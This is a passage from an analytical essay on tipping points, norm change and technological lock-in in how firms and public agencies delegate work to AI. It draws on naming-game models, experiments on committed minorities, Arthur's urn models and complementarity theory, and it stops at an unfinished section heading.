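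A firm may follow its competitors because it fears falling behind, or because their choice suggests that the technology is profitable. The second reason, learning, is a weaker basis for a lasting second stable state, because a firm that has used AI for a few years can go by its own results instead of its competitors' choices. Baumann and colleagues find larger effects among smaller firms and in less concentrated markets, as expected if competition matters, but the F-statistics in those two groups are below 3. In Italy, competitors' effect on robot adoption was at least as large in concentrated markets as in less concentrated ones, which suggests that learning plays some part.

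The experiments changed only what firms believed about their competitors. If competitors actually delegated more, they might also cut prices or answer customers faster, which would affect a firm even if it did not know AI was the cause. The full slope could therefore be higher than the experimental estimates, or lower if falling prices reduced the gain from delegating.

The estimates are even harder to apply to public bodies, because both experiments sampled businesses. A tax office does not lose taxpayers to the office in the next region, so the fear of falling behind should be weaker. It can still learn from other offices, and it may feel safer from criticism if they use the same system.

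### Experiments that could find a steep stretch

The cheapest method would be to survey firms about their thresholds. Researchers could ask insurers whether they would delegate claims handling to AI if 10 per cent of their competitors had done so, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. The share answering yes at each level would give the response curve directly, including any steep stretch. But the answers would be hypothetical, and few managers have faced such a choice.

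A more credible version would extend the two field experiments. Researchers could give similar firms true figures about different groups of competitors, telling one firm about a group where 15 per cent have delegated and another about a group where 45 per cent have. They could then estimate a separate slope for each range of expectations. This would take a very large sample. With about 3,000 firms, the standard error for robots in Italy was 0.2, too large to distinguish a slope of 1.2 from a slope of 1. Halving it would take about 12,000 firms for each range.

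Repeating such an experiment every year would also let researchers watch for critical slowing down without waiting for a shock. If the slope at the current level of delegation rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, recovery from shocks would be slowing. The European survey already runs every quarter, but it would need questions about delegation.

The most direct test would be to pay firms in many separate local markets to delegate one function for two years, varying the share of firms paid in each market, and then stop paying. If there are two stable states, delegation would stay high in markets pushed past the unstable point and fall back in the others. If there is only one, all the markets would return to the same level. The paid firms would have to keep the staff and records they need to take the function back. Otherwise, delegation could persist because those firms were unable to reverse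 it, rather than because firms influence one another.

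## Norms that change when a committed minority is large enough

An office may expect a person to sign every decision, even one that software has in effect made. This norm can outlast people's belief in it. A caseworker who leaves a rejected claim unsigned risks blame if her colleagues sign theirs, but not if they all stop signing. So everyone keeps signing because they expect the others to. If nobody else signed, a person who still did would look slow and distrustful of the system. Signing and not signing can therefore both be stable under the same conditions.

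A few people can change such a norm if they stop following it and never go back, whatever the consequences for them. Researchers have calculated how large this committed minority has to be and tested some of the predictions in the laboratory.

### A naming game with people who never give in

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) adapts the naming game, a model of how a population settles on a common word. Each person holds the old convention, B, the new one, A, or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her conventions to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other. If not, the listener adds it to the one she has. Committed people always voice A and ignore what they hear. Everyone else starts with B.

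Let p be the committed share of a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Among the rest, a share a holds only A, a share b holds only B, and a share m holds both. Then

db/dt = −ab + m² + bm − pb,

da/dt = −ab + m² + am + (3/2)pm.

Each unit of time has as many conversations as there are people. In the first equation, −ab stands for people who move into the mixed group after first hearing A from converts, and −pb for those who first hear it from the committed. m² and bm stand for mixed people who, on balance, return to B.

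For small p, the equations have a stable state in which most people still hold only B. The recovery rates in the table follow from linearising the equations at that state.

| Committed share p | Share holding only the old convention | Recovery rate | Time for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 9% | 74% | 0.12 | 5.8 |
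| 9.5% | 70% | 0.07 | 10 |
| 9.79% | 65%, then 0% | 0 | – |

Hackborn, Reznychenko and Zhang (2019) note in *Consensus Building by Committed Agents* that this state disappears in a fold at p ≈ 9.79 per cent. Recovery starts to slow unusually early before the fold, and its rate has already fallen by three-fifths when 5 per cent are committed. An observer would therefore have more warning than in most of the examples so far, provided that the committed minority grew slowly.

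Reversing the change is harder than in those examples. Once everyone holds A, that state is stable at every value of p, including zero, so A would remain even if the committed people changed their minds or left. Because the rules treat A and B alike, restoring B would take a new minority of about 10 per cent committed to B.

As in the Brock–Durlauf model, chance can move a small population to the other state before the fold. For a population of 100 with nine committed people, Xie and colleagues calculate a distribution with two peaks, one around the old state and one at the new consensus. An office of that size could change its habits with fewer than 10 per cent of its people committed.

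The 10 per cent figure also depends on details of the conversation. If only the listener revises her opinion, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when some people are more committed than others. In one simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), a single committed person converts a network of 327, where people talk in groups and do not always accept the group's consensus. The existence of a threshold is more robust than its exact size. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim added two parameters to the model in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) and still found a critical size for the minority.

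Xie and colleagues recommend their model for cases where people lose little by changing their minds or do so without deliberation. Those conditions may describe how staff pick up the habit of asking a chatbot first. The model fits poorly when the choice is whether to leave a benefit decision unsigned.

### The 25 per cent experiment

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, which gave players a reason to think before switching names. Total winnings could not fall below zero. Players saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was.

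Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, who made up 15 to 35 per cent of each group, then began using another name and stuck to it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 per cent or more, most of the other players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

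A quarter of the population is enough to change the norm because some players meet the new name unusually often by chance. In the model that Centola and colleagues use, each player remembers about 12 recent encounters and picks the name she saw most often, so a player who meets the new name a quarter of the time should keep the old one. But when a quarter of the population uses the new name, about one player in 70 will happen to have met it in more than half of her last 12 encounters. When 15 per cent use it, only about one in 1,500 will. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to meet the new name and switch too.

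The response curve makes this exact. If a share p is committed and x is the share of all choices that go to the new name, then

G(x) = p + (1 − p)H(x),

where H(x) is the probability that most of 12 random encounters show the new name, with ties split evenly. The curve leaves the diagonal at p ≈ 24.2 per cent, which is also the threshold in the simulations of Centola and colleagues. This is again a fold, but the slowing comes later than in the naming game. The recovery rate is still 0.92 when 15 per cent are committed and 0.71 at 20 per cent. It then falls to 0.41 at 23 per cent and 0.17 at 24. Two reasonable models of the same kind of norm thus disagree about how much notice an observer would get.

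The experiment cannot settle this, because each group had a committed minority of fixed size. Where the minority failed to change the norm, all the converts went back to the old name, as they should near a stable state, but Centola and colleagues did not compare how long this took for minorities of different sizes. The return times would be hard to measure anyway with two dozen players and about 45 rounds.

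Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. In their simulations, the threshold is just over 10 per cent if players remember four encounters and about 40 per cent if they remember 100, so an office with long-serving staff should be harder to tip. In their supplement, the threshold is below 10 per cent if players value agreement on the new name twice as highly as agreement on the old one.

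### When everyone would prefer to change

People usually care which norm they live under. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020, a working paper revised and published in 2021) examines norms that most people have come to dislike. The experiment used 1,020 students in 54 laboratory societies, usually of 20 people each. In each period the players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then players, one by one and at random, began to earn more from green, until everyone did.

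Two players who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour was rarer in the society. The first people to switch therefore paid the most. Let v be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and k the maximum penalty. A player who does not expect her own example to move anyone else should switch once the share of green reaches

f = ½(1 − v/k).

A gain of 14 per cent of the penalty gives a threshold, f, of 43 per cent, and a gain of 40 per cent gives one of 30 per cent. Players who hope to speed up the change have lower thresholds, and some will start it. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that there would be enough such players if f was below about 35 per cent, which means a gain of at least 30 per cent of the penalty.

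| Condition | Threshold f | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher gain from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Ten players instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
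| Reward for those who lead a successful change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' VoxEU summary, reports that the share of green never exceeded 20 per cent in the baseline societies. It also reports ten changes instead of nine in the two conditions that made preferences public. Change was even harder when players set the penalty themselves. Players who still preferred blue punished deviation, and then those who preferred green did too, to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

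The 35 per cent in this study and the 25 per cent in the naming experiment measure different things. The 35 per cent is the share of other players who must switch before an ordinary player gains by switching too, while the 25 per cent is the share of people who never yield. Everall and colleagues, who find critical masses from 10 to 43 per cent across the literature, acknowledge that such quantities have different dimensions. Anyone who applies one of these numbers to delegation has to specify which kind of share it represents.

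For the signature norm, v would be the time saved by not signing and k the blame for being the exception. Better AI raises v and lowers the threshold, and the norm should give way quite suddenly once v passes about 0.3k. Andreoni and colleagues suggest using their design to test early-warning signals. This would be worthwhile because the experimenter knows the threshold and can approach it repeatedly, but the game would have to be slower. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, gives the chance of a switch in preference as 10 per cent per period, so most players prefer green after only seven periods, which leaves hardly any time to watch a deviation fade.

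### Duties backed by law

Efferson warns against generalizing from conventions such as names or which side of the road to drive on, where people want only to agree with one another, and want this equally and constantly over time. When groups define themselves by opposite norms, there may be no tipping point. That could happen with signatures if doctors or judges came to see signing as part of what distinguishes them from software. Each camp could then have a committed core. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* studies a version of the naming game with two such cores and finds two stable states for some combinations of their sizes and only one for the others.

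Law changes the calculation in another way. A colleague's disapproval fades as more people stop signing, but a legal penalty need not. Suppose an unsigned decision carries an expected penalty L, however common such decisions are. The gain from not signing is then v − L, and the threshold becomes

f = ½ + (L − v)/(2k).

If L is at least v + k, the threshold is 100 per cent or more, and an official would go on signing even if nobody else did. There is then only one stable state, and no committed minority can tip it. The exception is a law that officials enforce less as violations spread, because L then falls as x rises and the feedback returns.

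Repeal can then tip such a norm overnight. If v = 0.4k and L = 1.5k, f is 105 per cent. Without L it is 30 per cent, low enough for a rapid change in the laboratory. While the law stood, nobody's decision depended on what others did, so recovery would have been fast until the last day. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right side of the road in ten minutes on 3 September 1967, as Efferson recounts, because the government told everyone at once. Swedish drivers would have shown no wavering beforehand. But *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that such interventions usually follow a change in public attitudes. Early signs of a change in professional duties are more likely to appear in consultations and draft bills than in how officials behave.

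### Hidden use of AI at work

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which people expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users this way. Managers who seldom used AI were less inclined to hire a candidate who used it, while managers who used it often did not penalize the candidate. If using AI makes a manager more tolerant of it, the social penalty k shrinks as use spreads, which is the feedback a norm needs in order to tip. But this comparison is between different managers, and tolerant people may have taken up AI sooner.

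People also trust someone less when that person admits to using AI for a task, Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Trust fell further when somebody else revealed it. Disclosing AI use is therefore better than being exposed, but anyone who doesn't expect to be caught has a reason to hide it. Many employees seem to reason this way. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, more than half of the employees who used AI said they concealed it.

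Concealment makes the old norm look stronger than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of caseworkers let AI draft their decisions and sign the result unread, but each believes that only a few colleagues do the same. Everyone still signs, so a count of signatures would suggest that the norm is fully intact, even though it now covers only the signature. Signing would also recover quickly from small disturbances, but that recovery would not show who makes the decisions. Edits, overrides and the time spent on each file would be better evidence.

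It also means that publicity could set off a rapid change. In the experiments of Andreoni and colleagues, a poll or public information tipped most societies even though gains and penalties stayed the same. An employer that published the results of an anonymous survey of AI use might do the same, deliberately or not. Where few people use AI, publishing the results could instead discourage change. In the laboratory, instant feedback led to fewer attempts at change because it showed would-be leaders that most others still chose blue, the existing norm.

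### A critical mass of states

The best-known theory of this kind for governments is the norm life cycle, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade some states to adopt a norm. Once enough have adopted it, other states join in a cascade, seeking legitimacy and esteem, often without pressure at home. In the last stage, states take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point between the first two stages and suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, since some are critical to the norm's purpose. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported in spring 1997 and some 120 signed that December.

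The one-third figure for states adopting a norm is a rule of thumb drawn from norms that succeeded. Showing that it is a threshold would also require evidence on norms that reached a third of states and then stopped spreading. Fast growth after that point is equally consistent with simple contagion, which needs no threshold. The theory also doesn't cover what would happen if some adopters left, so it does not establish a second stable state.

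The record on automated government decisions does not fit the life cycle well. In 1978 France restricted official decisions based solely on the automated profiling of a person. The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 gave people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, and the General Data Protection Regulation has applied a similar rule since 2018. A chart of countries would show more than two dozen adopting the norm together, because they belong to one legal order in which a single negotiation binds all members. Counting them as separate adopters would suggest a cascade that did not take place.

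States have also moved the other way without any visible critical mass. The European rule lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law includes safeguards. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative acts since 2017, where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion. Sweden's administrative procedure act, in force since 2018, expressly mentions automated decisions. Australian social security and migration laws have let computer programs make decisions since the early 2000s. Canada's 2019 directive requires a person to make the final decision in the two highest of its four impact levels. In 2025 the United Kingdom relaxed its own version of the European rule, mainly for decisions that do not rely on sensitive data. Some of these governments have withdrawn systems after trying them, and most have settled on leaving routine cases to machines and serious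 ones to people, so both norms survive for different decisions.

The dates of these laws cannot show whether the states copied one another, because the states shared large caseloads, tight budgets and software suppliers (the reflection problem). There are also far fewer cases than in the studies of firms. Better evidence would come from a state that learned of another's practice for reasons unrelated to its own needs, or from drafting records that show whose text a ministry used. Measuring recovery is even less promising, because a country changes such a law perhaps once a decade, and statutes lack the small, frequent deviations that an early-warning indicator requires. Those deviations might occur within a single agency, in the share of cases that officials decide against the software's recommendation.

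## Increasing returns and lock-in to one technology

Norms depend on what people expect of one another, but a technology can become better or cheaper as people gain experience with it, even if nobody cares what others think. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and W. Brian Arthur's model of it became the standard account of lock-in. Unlike the firms in most of the models so far, Arthur's adopters choose once and never reconsider, so a slow recovery means something different in his model.

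### Two types of adopter

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two new technologies, A and B, competing for adopters who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half the adopters, the R-type, prefer A, and half, the S-type, prefer B. Each adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to later adopters. Puffert, an economic historian, illustrates this with the following payoffs, where a and b are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B.

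| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

An S-type adopter chooses A over B when A leads by more than 20, because the lead is then worth more than her 2-point preference for B. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. B locks in the same way when it is 20 ahead.

Until then, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so each adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The lead follows a random walk that ends when it reaches either of two absorbing barriers. If indifferent adopters choose the leading technology, the barriers are at +20 and −20, and the walk takes an average of 20 × 20 = 400 adopters to reach one. Half of all walks end in lock-in within about 300 adopters, but one in twenty takes more than 1,050.

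Lock-in is barely visible in market shares when it happens. If A locks in at the 400th adopter, 210 have chosen A and 190 have chosen B, a split of 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. Every later adopter chooses A, but its share reaches 90 per cent only after 1,900 adoptions in total.

Chance decides the outcome only when the two sides are closely matched. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind the article, the distance to each barrier depends on how strongly one type prefers its favourite and how fast returns grow. If R-types preferred A by 4 points instead of 2, B would need a lead of 40 to win them over, while A would still need only 20 to win over the S-types. A would then win two times out of three. Unequal numbers of the two types have an even larger effect. If 55 per cent of adopters are R-types and both barriers are 20 away, the formula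 for unequal numbers in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 98 per cent chance of winning.

Small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A's lead reaches 100, an S-type adopter needs more than 8 extra points to choose B, almost as much as B's entire payoff to her at the start. But lock-in depends on returns that rise without limit. Arthur notes that if the gains from learning run out, both technologies can keep a share of the market. With diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less attractive, the barriers push the walk back and the market settles at an even split.

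### The generalised urn

A more general model replaces the two types with a probability. Suppose n adopters have chosen and a share x(n) of them chose A. The next adopter chooses A with probability f(x(n)). If she does, the share rises by (1 − x)/(n + 1), and if not, it falls by x/(n + 1). Therefore

x(n + 1) = x(n) + [f(x(n)) − x(n) + noise]/(n + 1),

where the noise is the difference between her actual choice, counted as 1 or 0, and its probability. Mathematicians call this a generalised urn, because it is like adding a red or a black ball to an urn with a probability that depends on the mix already inside.

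The function f works like the response curve in the earlier sections, with stable and unstable points in the same places, except that x now counts all past choices. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991) show in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* that, under mild conditions, the share can end at any stable point but never at an unstable one.

They give an example in which buyers don't know which of two equally good technologies to choose. Each new buyer asks an odd number of existing users and follows the majority with probability α. Suppose she asks three and α is 0.9. The chance that at least two of the three use A is 3x² − 2x³, so

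f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³).

This is the response curve of the invented population in the first section at c = 10 per cent. A's market share settles at either 14.6 or 85.4 per cent, depending on early choices. When buyers ask three users, there are two stable shares only if α is above five-sixths, because the slope at the midpoint, 1.5(2α − 1), must exceed 1. Dosi and colleagues claim that any α above one half is enough when buyers ask more than one user, but that threshold is too low for three users.

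If each buyer asks one user and always copies the answer, the chance that the next buyer chooses A equals A's current share, so f(x) = x. This is the linear Pólya urn, the oldest model of this kind, in which every share is a resting point. If the process starts with one user of each technology, A's final share is equally likely to be anything between zero and 100 per cent. The share settles only because each new choice changes it less as the number of users grows. If it settled at 63 per cent, nothing would return it there after a disturbance, so a market can look settled for years without having a stable state. Because the slope of f is 1 everywhere, the recovery rate is zero from the start, even though no switch is approaching.

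### A path chosen from an undecided start

A fold removes a state in which a population has already settled, whereas lock-in in Arthur's model begins with no settled state. While A's lead is between the barriers, a lead of five is no more likely to shrink than to grow, so there is no recovery whose speed could be measured. An observer who tracked the lead would see both of the usual warning signs from the beginning, because its variance across possible histories grows with every adopter and each value is close to the one before. Neither sign can be used to predict which technology will win, or when.

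The urn with two stable shares also keeps the same f throughout. Chance moves the market into one basin or the other while there are few adopters, and later choices can hardly move it out. The other stable state remains available in principle, and a second market with the same products may well end there.

A fold can still occur in an urn model if an outside condition shifts f. Suppose A becomes so good that the low stable share disappears. New buyers then favour A more than before, but the old choices still count in the total, so A's share rises slowly, and the more old choices there are, the slower it rises.

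### Recovery that slows because the past accumulates

Near a stable point, a small deviation ε follows dε/dn ≈ −(1 − f′)ε/n, where f′ is the slope of f at that point. It therefore dies away as

ε ∝ n^−(1 − f′).

*Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (Mori and Hisakado, 2015) applies this law to an urn in which f has the same tanh form as the response curve of the Brock–Durlauf model. The exponent 1 − f′ is the familiar recovery rate, measured against the logarithm of the number of adoptions instead of time.

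At the low stable share in the example, f′ is 0.6, so a deviation from that share halves when the number of adoptions has grown by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The table assumes that 1,000 adopters arrive each year and that f never changes.

| Adoptions so far | Recovery rate per year | Years for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 9.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 23 |
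| 10,000 | 0.04 | 47 |

In the first section, the recovery rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03 as the population came very close to its fold. Here it falls almost as far with no fold nearby, so someone who plotted the recovery rate over time would wrongly conclude that a fold was approaching.

Growth in adoption can hide the effect for a while. If the total grows at a constant proportional rate g, the recovery rate per year stays constant at g(1 − f′). With g at 0.5 a year, roughly the pace at which AI use spread among US firms from 2023 to 2025, the recovery rate would be 0.20. If g later fell to 0.1 because most firms had adopted, the recovery rate would drop to 0.04. The warning would therefore appear just as the market matured, when people are also most likely to worry about lock-in.

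Two checks help expose the false signal. The first is to measure recovery against the logarithm of total adoptions, which removes the effect of a growing stock. The second is to see whether fluctuations grow as recovery slows, as they do near a fold. In an ageing urn they shrink, because each new choice is a smaller fraction of the total.

Even with the right scale, the slope is hard to estimate. Mori and Hisakado tried to estimate it from the correlation between the first choice and later ones over 400,000 choices. When social influence was 20 to 50 per cent above the critical strength in the symmetric case, their estimates were far from the true slope, probably because the series was too short. At the critical point, deviations shrink only as a power of the logarithm of n. Few markets for AI will produce 400,000 comparable decisions under constant conditions.

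Markets locked in to different technologies may also recover at different speeds. Kaniovski and Pflug (1995) show that an urn can approach its different end states at different rates. One industry may therefore return more slowly than another because f has a different shape around its state, even when neither industry is close to a switch.

### When new choices replace old ones

The false signal comes from giving old choices permanent weight. Firms renew contracts and retire software, so suppose that each existing choice comes up for renewal at a rate δ while the total number of users grows at a rate g. The share then follows

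dx/dt = (δ + g)[f(x) − x],

and its recovery rate is (δ + g)(1 − f′). With no growth and one review a year, this is the law of motion from the first section. Folds, hysteresis and critical slowing down then have their ordinary meaning again.

Three-year contracts (δ = ⅓) would limit the false signal in the example but not remove it. As growth slowed from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, the recovery rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and it could not fall below 0.13 even if growth stopped. An observer would need to know contract lengths and market growth to interpret such a decline.

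*Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviors of autocorrelation function* (Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama, 2021) varies the weight of old choices in a linear urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and every choice keeps its full weight for ever, a first adopter who picks A makes each later adopter 33 percentage points more likely to pick A than if she had picked B. If only recent choices count, or if a choice's weight fades exponentially, her influence disappears exponentially and A's share returns to a fixed average. If the weight falls as a power of age, her influence disappears only when the exponent is at least 1. A market can therefore replace all its contracts and still depend on its early choices if reputations or technical standards fade slowly enough.

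### The dispute over lock-in

Arthur also argued that a market can lock in to the worse technology. In his example all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter, and its value rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A still better for the next, so no one ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if it had been adopted as many times.

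The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that somebody would notice the missed profit. As Puffert recounts the argument, an owner of B could sell below cost until B caught up and then raise the price. In the example, that owner would have to give the first 20 adopters subsidies totaling about 63 points. If the owner waited until 100 people had adopted A, the total would rise to about 435 points, which could still be worth paying if enough adopters were yet to come. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that a bad outcome should last only when escaping it costs more than it is worth, and they see no reason to call such an outcome inefficient.

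They also attacked the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with it because early typing schools taught it, even though the later Dvorak keyboard was better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for a large Dvorak advantage came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomist Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Puffert judges that, on either figure, Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that retraining everyone would not be worth the cost appears to stand.

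Puffert, who has defended the importance of history in such cases, answers that adopters and suppliers often can't foresee which technology will turn out better. He also describes a case where people knew of the better option but did not adopt it. British railways kept small, antiquated coal wagons until the nationalisations after the Second World War. Scott estimated that replacing them could have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

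For delegation to AI, whether a market can leave an outcome matters more than whether the outcome is efficient, since a good outcome can be as hard to leave as a bad one. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that leaving is easier when some people foresee the gain and can organise others to pursue it. A market with such people can move from one stable state to another even if every small deviation dies away, so a fast recovery rate does not show that the market is stuck.

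Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies in markets lacked empirical support, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." A public agency has no shareholders who profit from a bold switch, so their optimism about escaping lock-in applies only in part to government.

### Which supplier of AI?

The choice between suppliers fits the model fairly well at first sight. If more insurers buy claims software from one company, that company sees more kinds of claims, more consultants learn to install the software, and other software firms connect their products to it. This makes the software more valuable to the next insurer.

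Switching costs are also often called lock-in, but they work differently from increasing returns. An insurer that has tested its instructions on one model and built its checks around that model's errors will hesitate to switch, but this gives other insurers no reason to choose the same model. In the equation above, switching costs lower δ, the rate at which firms reconsider. This slows the recovery of market shares but does not make f steeper, so switching costs cannot create a second stable state on their own. Evidence that a whole market is locked in has to come from what new customers choose.

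In a survey of about 150 technical leaders that the investment firm Menlo Ventures published in July 2025, only 11 per cent had changed their supplier of language models in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent. With so little switching, most of the new use must have gone to rivals, whereas after lock-in it would have gone to the leader. The figures are only indicative, because Menlo had invested in Anthropic, the rival that gained most, and many firms use several suppliers at once.

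The arrival of new products helps to explain such reversals. Standard urn models fix the list of options at the start. In Marengo and Zeppini's *The arrival of the new*, new options can appear, and each one that succeeds makes further arrivals more likely. In their simulations, incumbents dominate for a time and then lose their place to later successes. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, likewise show that one option can stop dominating a market if competition rewards the leader but each option's own improvements bring diminishing returns. An AI supplier that leads today has to keep its lead through every new generation of models.

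Switching may be different for the cloud services through which many firms reach AI models and where they store their data. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider in a year. Charges for moving data out were one obstacle. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave and phases out switching fees. If the law works, δ will rise and market shares will recover faster, even if customers' preferences don't change.

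Procurement rules affect both δ and f. A public agency that signs a five-year contract reconsiders at a rate of about 0.2 a year. If several agencies buy through a shared contract because others already use it, each purchase makes the next more likely, and f becomes steeper. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor, for instance by securing the right to move data and models elsewhere. Such clauses make it possible to leave a vendor but do not ensure that a rival has survived to take over the contract.

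### AI or people?

Now let A stand for AI and B for people. An agency can be free to change its AI supplier every year and still be unable to return the work to people. If it moved its benefit decisions from one company's model to another's within a month, statistics on suppliers would show an active market, but the share of decisions delegated to AI would stay the same. Easy switching between suppliers may even encourage delegation, because it protects a buyer from a supplier that raises its prices or fails.

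Arthur's model also assumes that neither technology is established at the start, but people have done this work for as long as insurers and tax offices have existed, and organisations were built around having people do it. A move to AI therefore leaves an established state, and the theory of folds may apply where Arthur's random walk does not. The random walk is a better guide to new tasks that nobody has yet assigned, such as checking the output of other AI systems. A few early decisions could settle whether people or software do those tasks.

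Improvement in AI counts as increasing returns only to the extent that delegation causes it. A better model that a laboratory would have released anyway only changes the control parameter. Delegation contributes to improvement if records of delegated claims make the next system better at handling claims, or if revenue from delegation pays for research. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by comparing functions that use the same general model. If AI improved fastest at the functions that organisations had delegated most, and tests on new cases confirmed this, increasing returns would be the more likely explanation.

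Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in is for the owner of B to sell below cost to win early customers. AI suppliers can do this because they own their products, but nobody owns human claims handling in the same way. An insurer that paid to preserve the occupation would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could hire the people it had trained. If too few people remained, each insurer might prefer a larger pool of claims staff and still have no reason to pay for one. A government could pay for training places or require minimum staffing, but it would need to act before the remaining staff had lost their skills.

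## Complementary changes within and between firms

An insurer that hands its claims to AI has to change more than its software. It may have to move staff, rewrite the rules on who can approve a payment, and connect the claims system to the accounts department. Economists call such changes complements if each one makes the others more worthwhile. Complements can keep a firm from changing at all, which looks much like the low stable state described in earlier sections. But a firm held back by complements within its own operations behaves differently from one that is waiting for other firms to change.

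The mathematical term for this is supermodularity. Let a be 1 if a firm adopts AI and 0 if it does not, and let b be 1 if it reorganises and 0 if it does not. Its profit π(a, b) is supermodular if

π(1, 1) − π(0, 1) ≥ π(1, 0) − π(0, 0),

which means that AI adds at least as much to profit in the new organisation as in the old one. Take a firm with these profits:

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
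|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 7 |
| AI | 8 | 14 |

AI adds 7 to this firm's profit if the firm has reorganised and subtracts 2 if it has not. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the same idea to explain why manufacturers tended to change their machines, inventories and product lines together.

### A firm that changes one thing at a time

A manager who tries AI without reorganising sees profit fall from 10 to 8 and goes back. One who reorganises first sees it fall to 7 and also goes back. The firm stays at 10, although an owner who made both changes at once would earn 14.

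Suppose that better AI adds v to the profit of any firm that uses it. An owner who can adopt AI and reorganise at the same time does so once 14 + v exceeds 10, which happens when v rises above −4, and reverses both changes when v falls back below −4. A manager who changes one thing at a time adopts AI only when 8 + v exceeds 10, so v must rise above 2. She then reorganises too, and afterwards gives up AI only if v falls below −7. Her firm therefore shows hysteresis even though she ignores what other firms do.

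A population of such firms does not have two stable states in the sense used so far. At v = 0, if a government programme gets 5 per cent of firms to make both changes, those firms stay changed and the rest stay as they were. The delegation share stays at its new level, neither falling back nor climbing further, so the population has no basins of attraction and no recovery rate.

Now suppose that each year one firm in ten gets an owner who considers both changes together. About half the firms will have changed after seven years, and all of them eventually will. Complementarity slows adoption, but full adoption is the only stable state. The population approaches it at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, and this slow rate does not indicate a coming switch.

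This assumes that somebody has authority over both changes. In a public agency, one department may buy the software while a ministry sets the procedures. If both care about the same result, they face a game with two equilibria, because neither gains by changing alone. A meeting might be enough to move them to the better equilibrium, but if new procedures need a new law, the agency could wait for years. Even then, each agency faces its own coordination problem, and solving it in one does not solve it in another.

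### Why AI alone can make a firm worse

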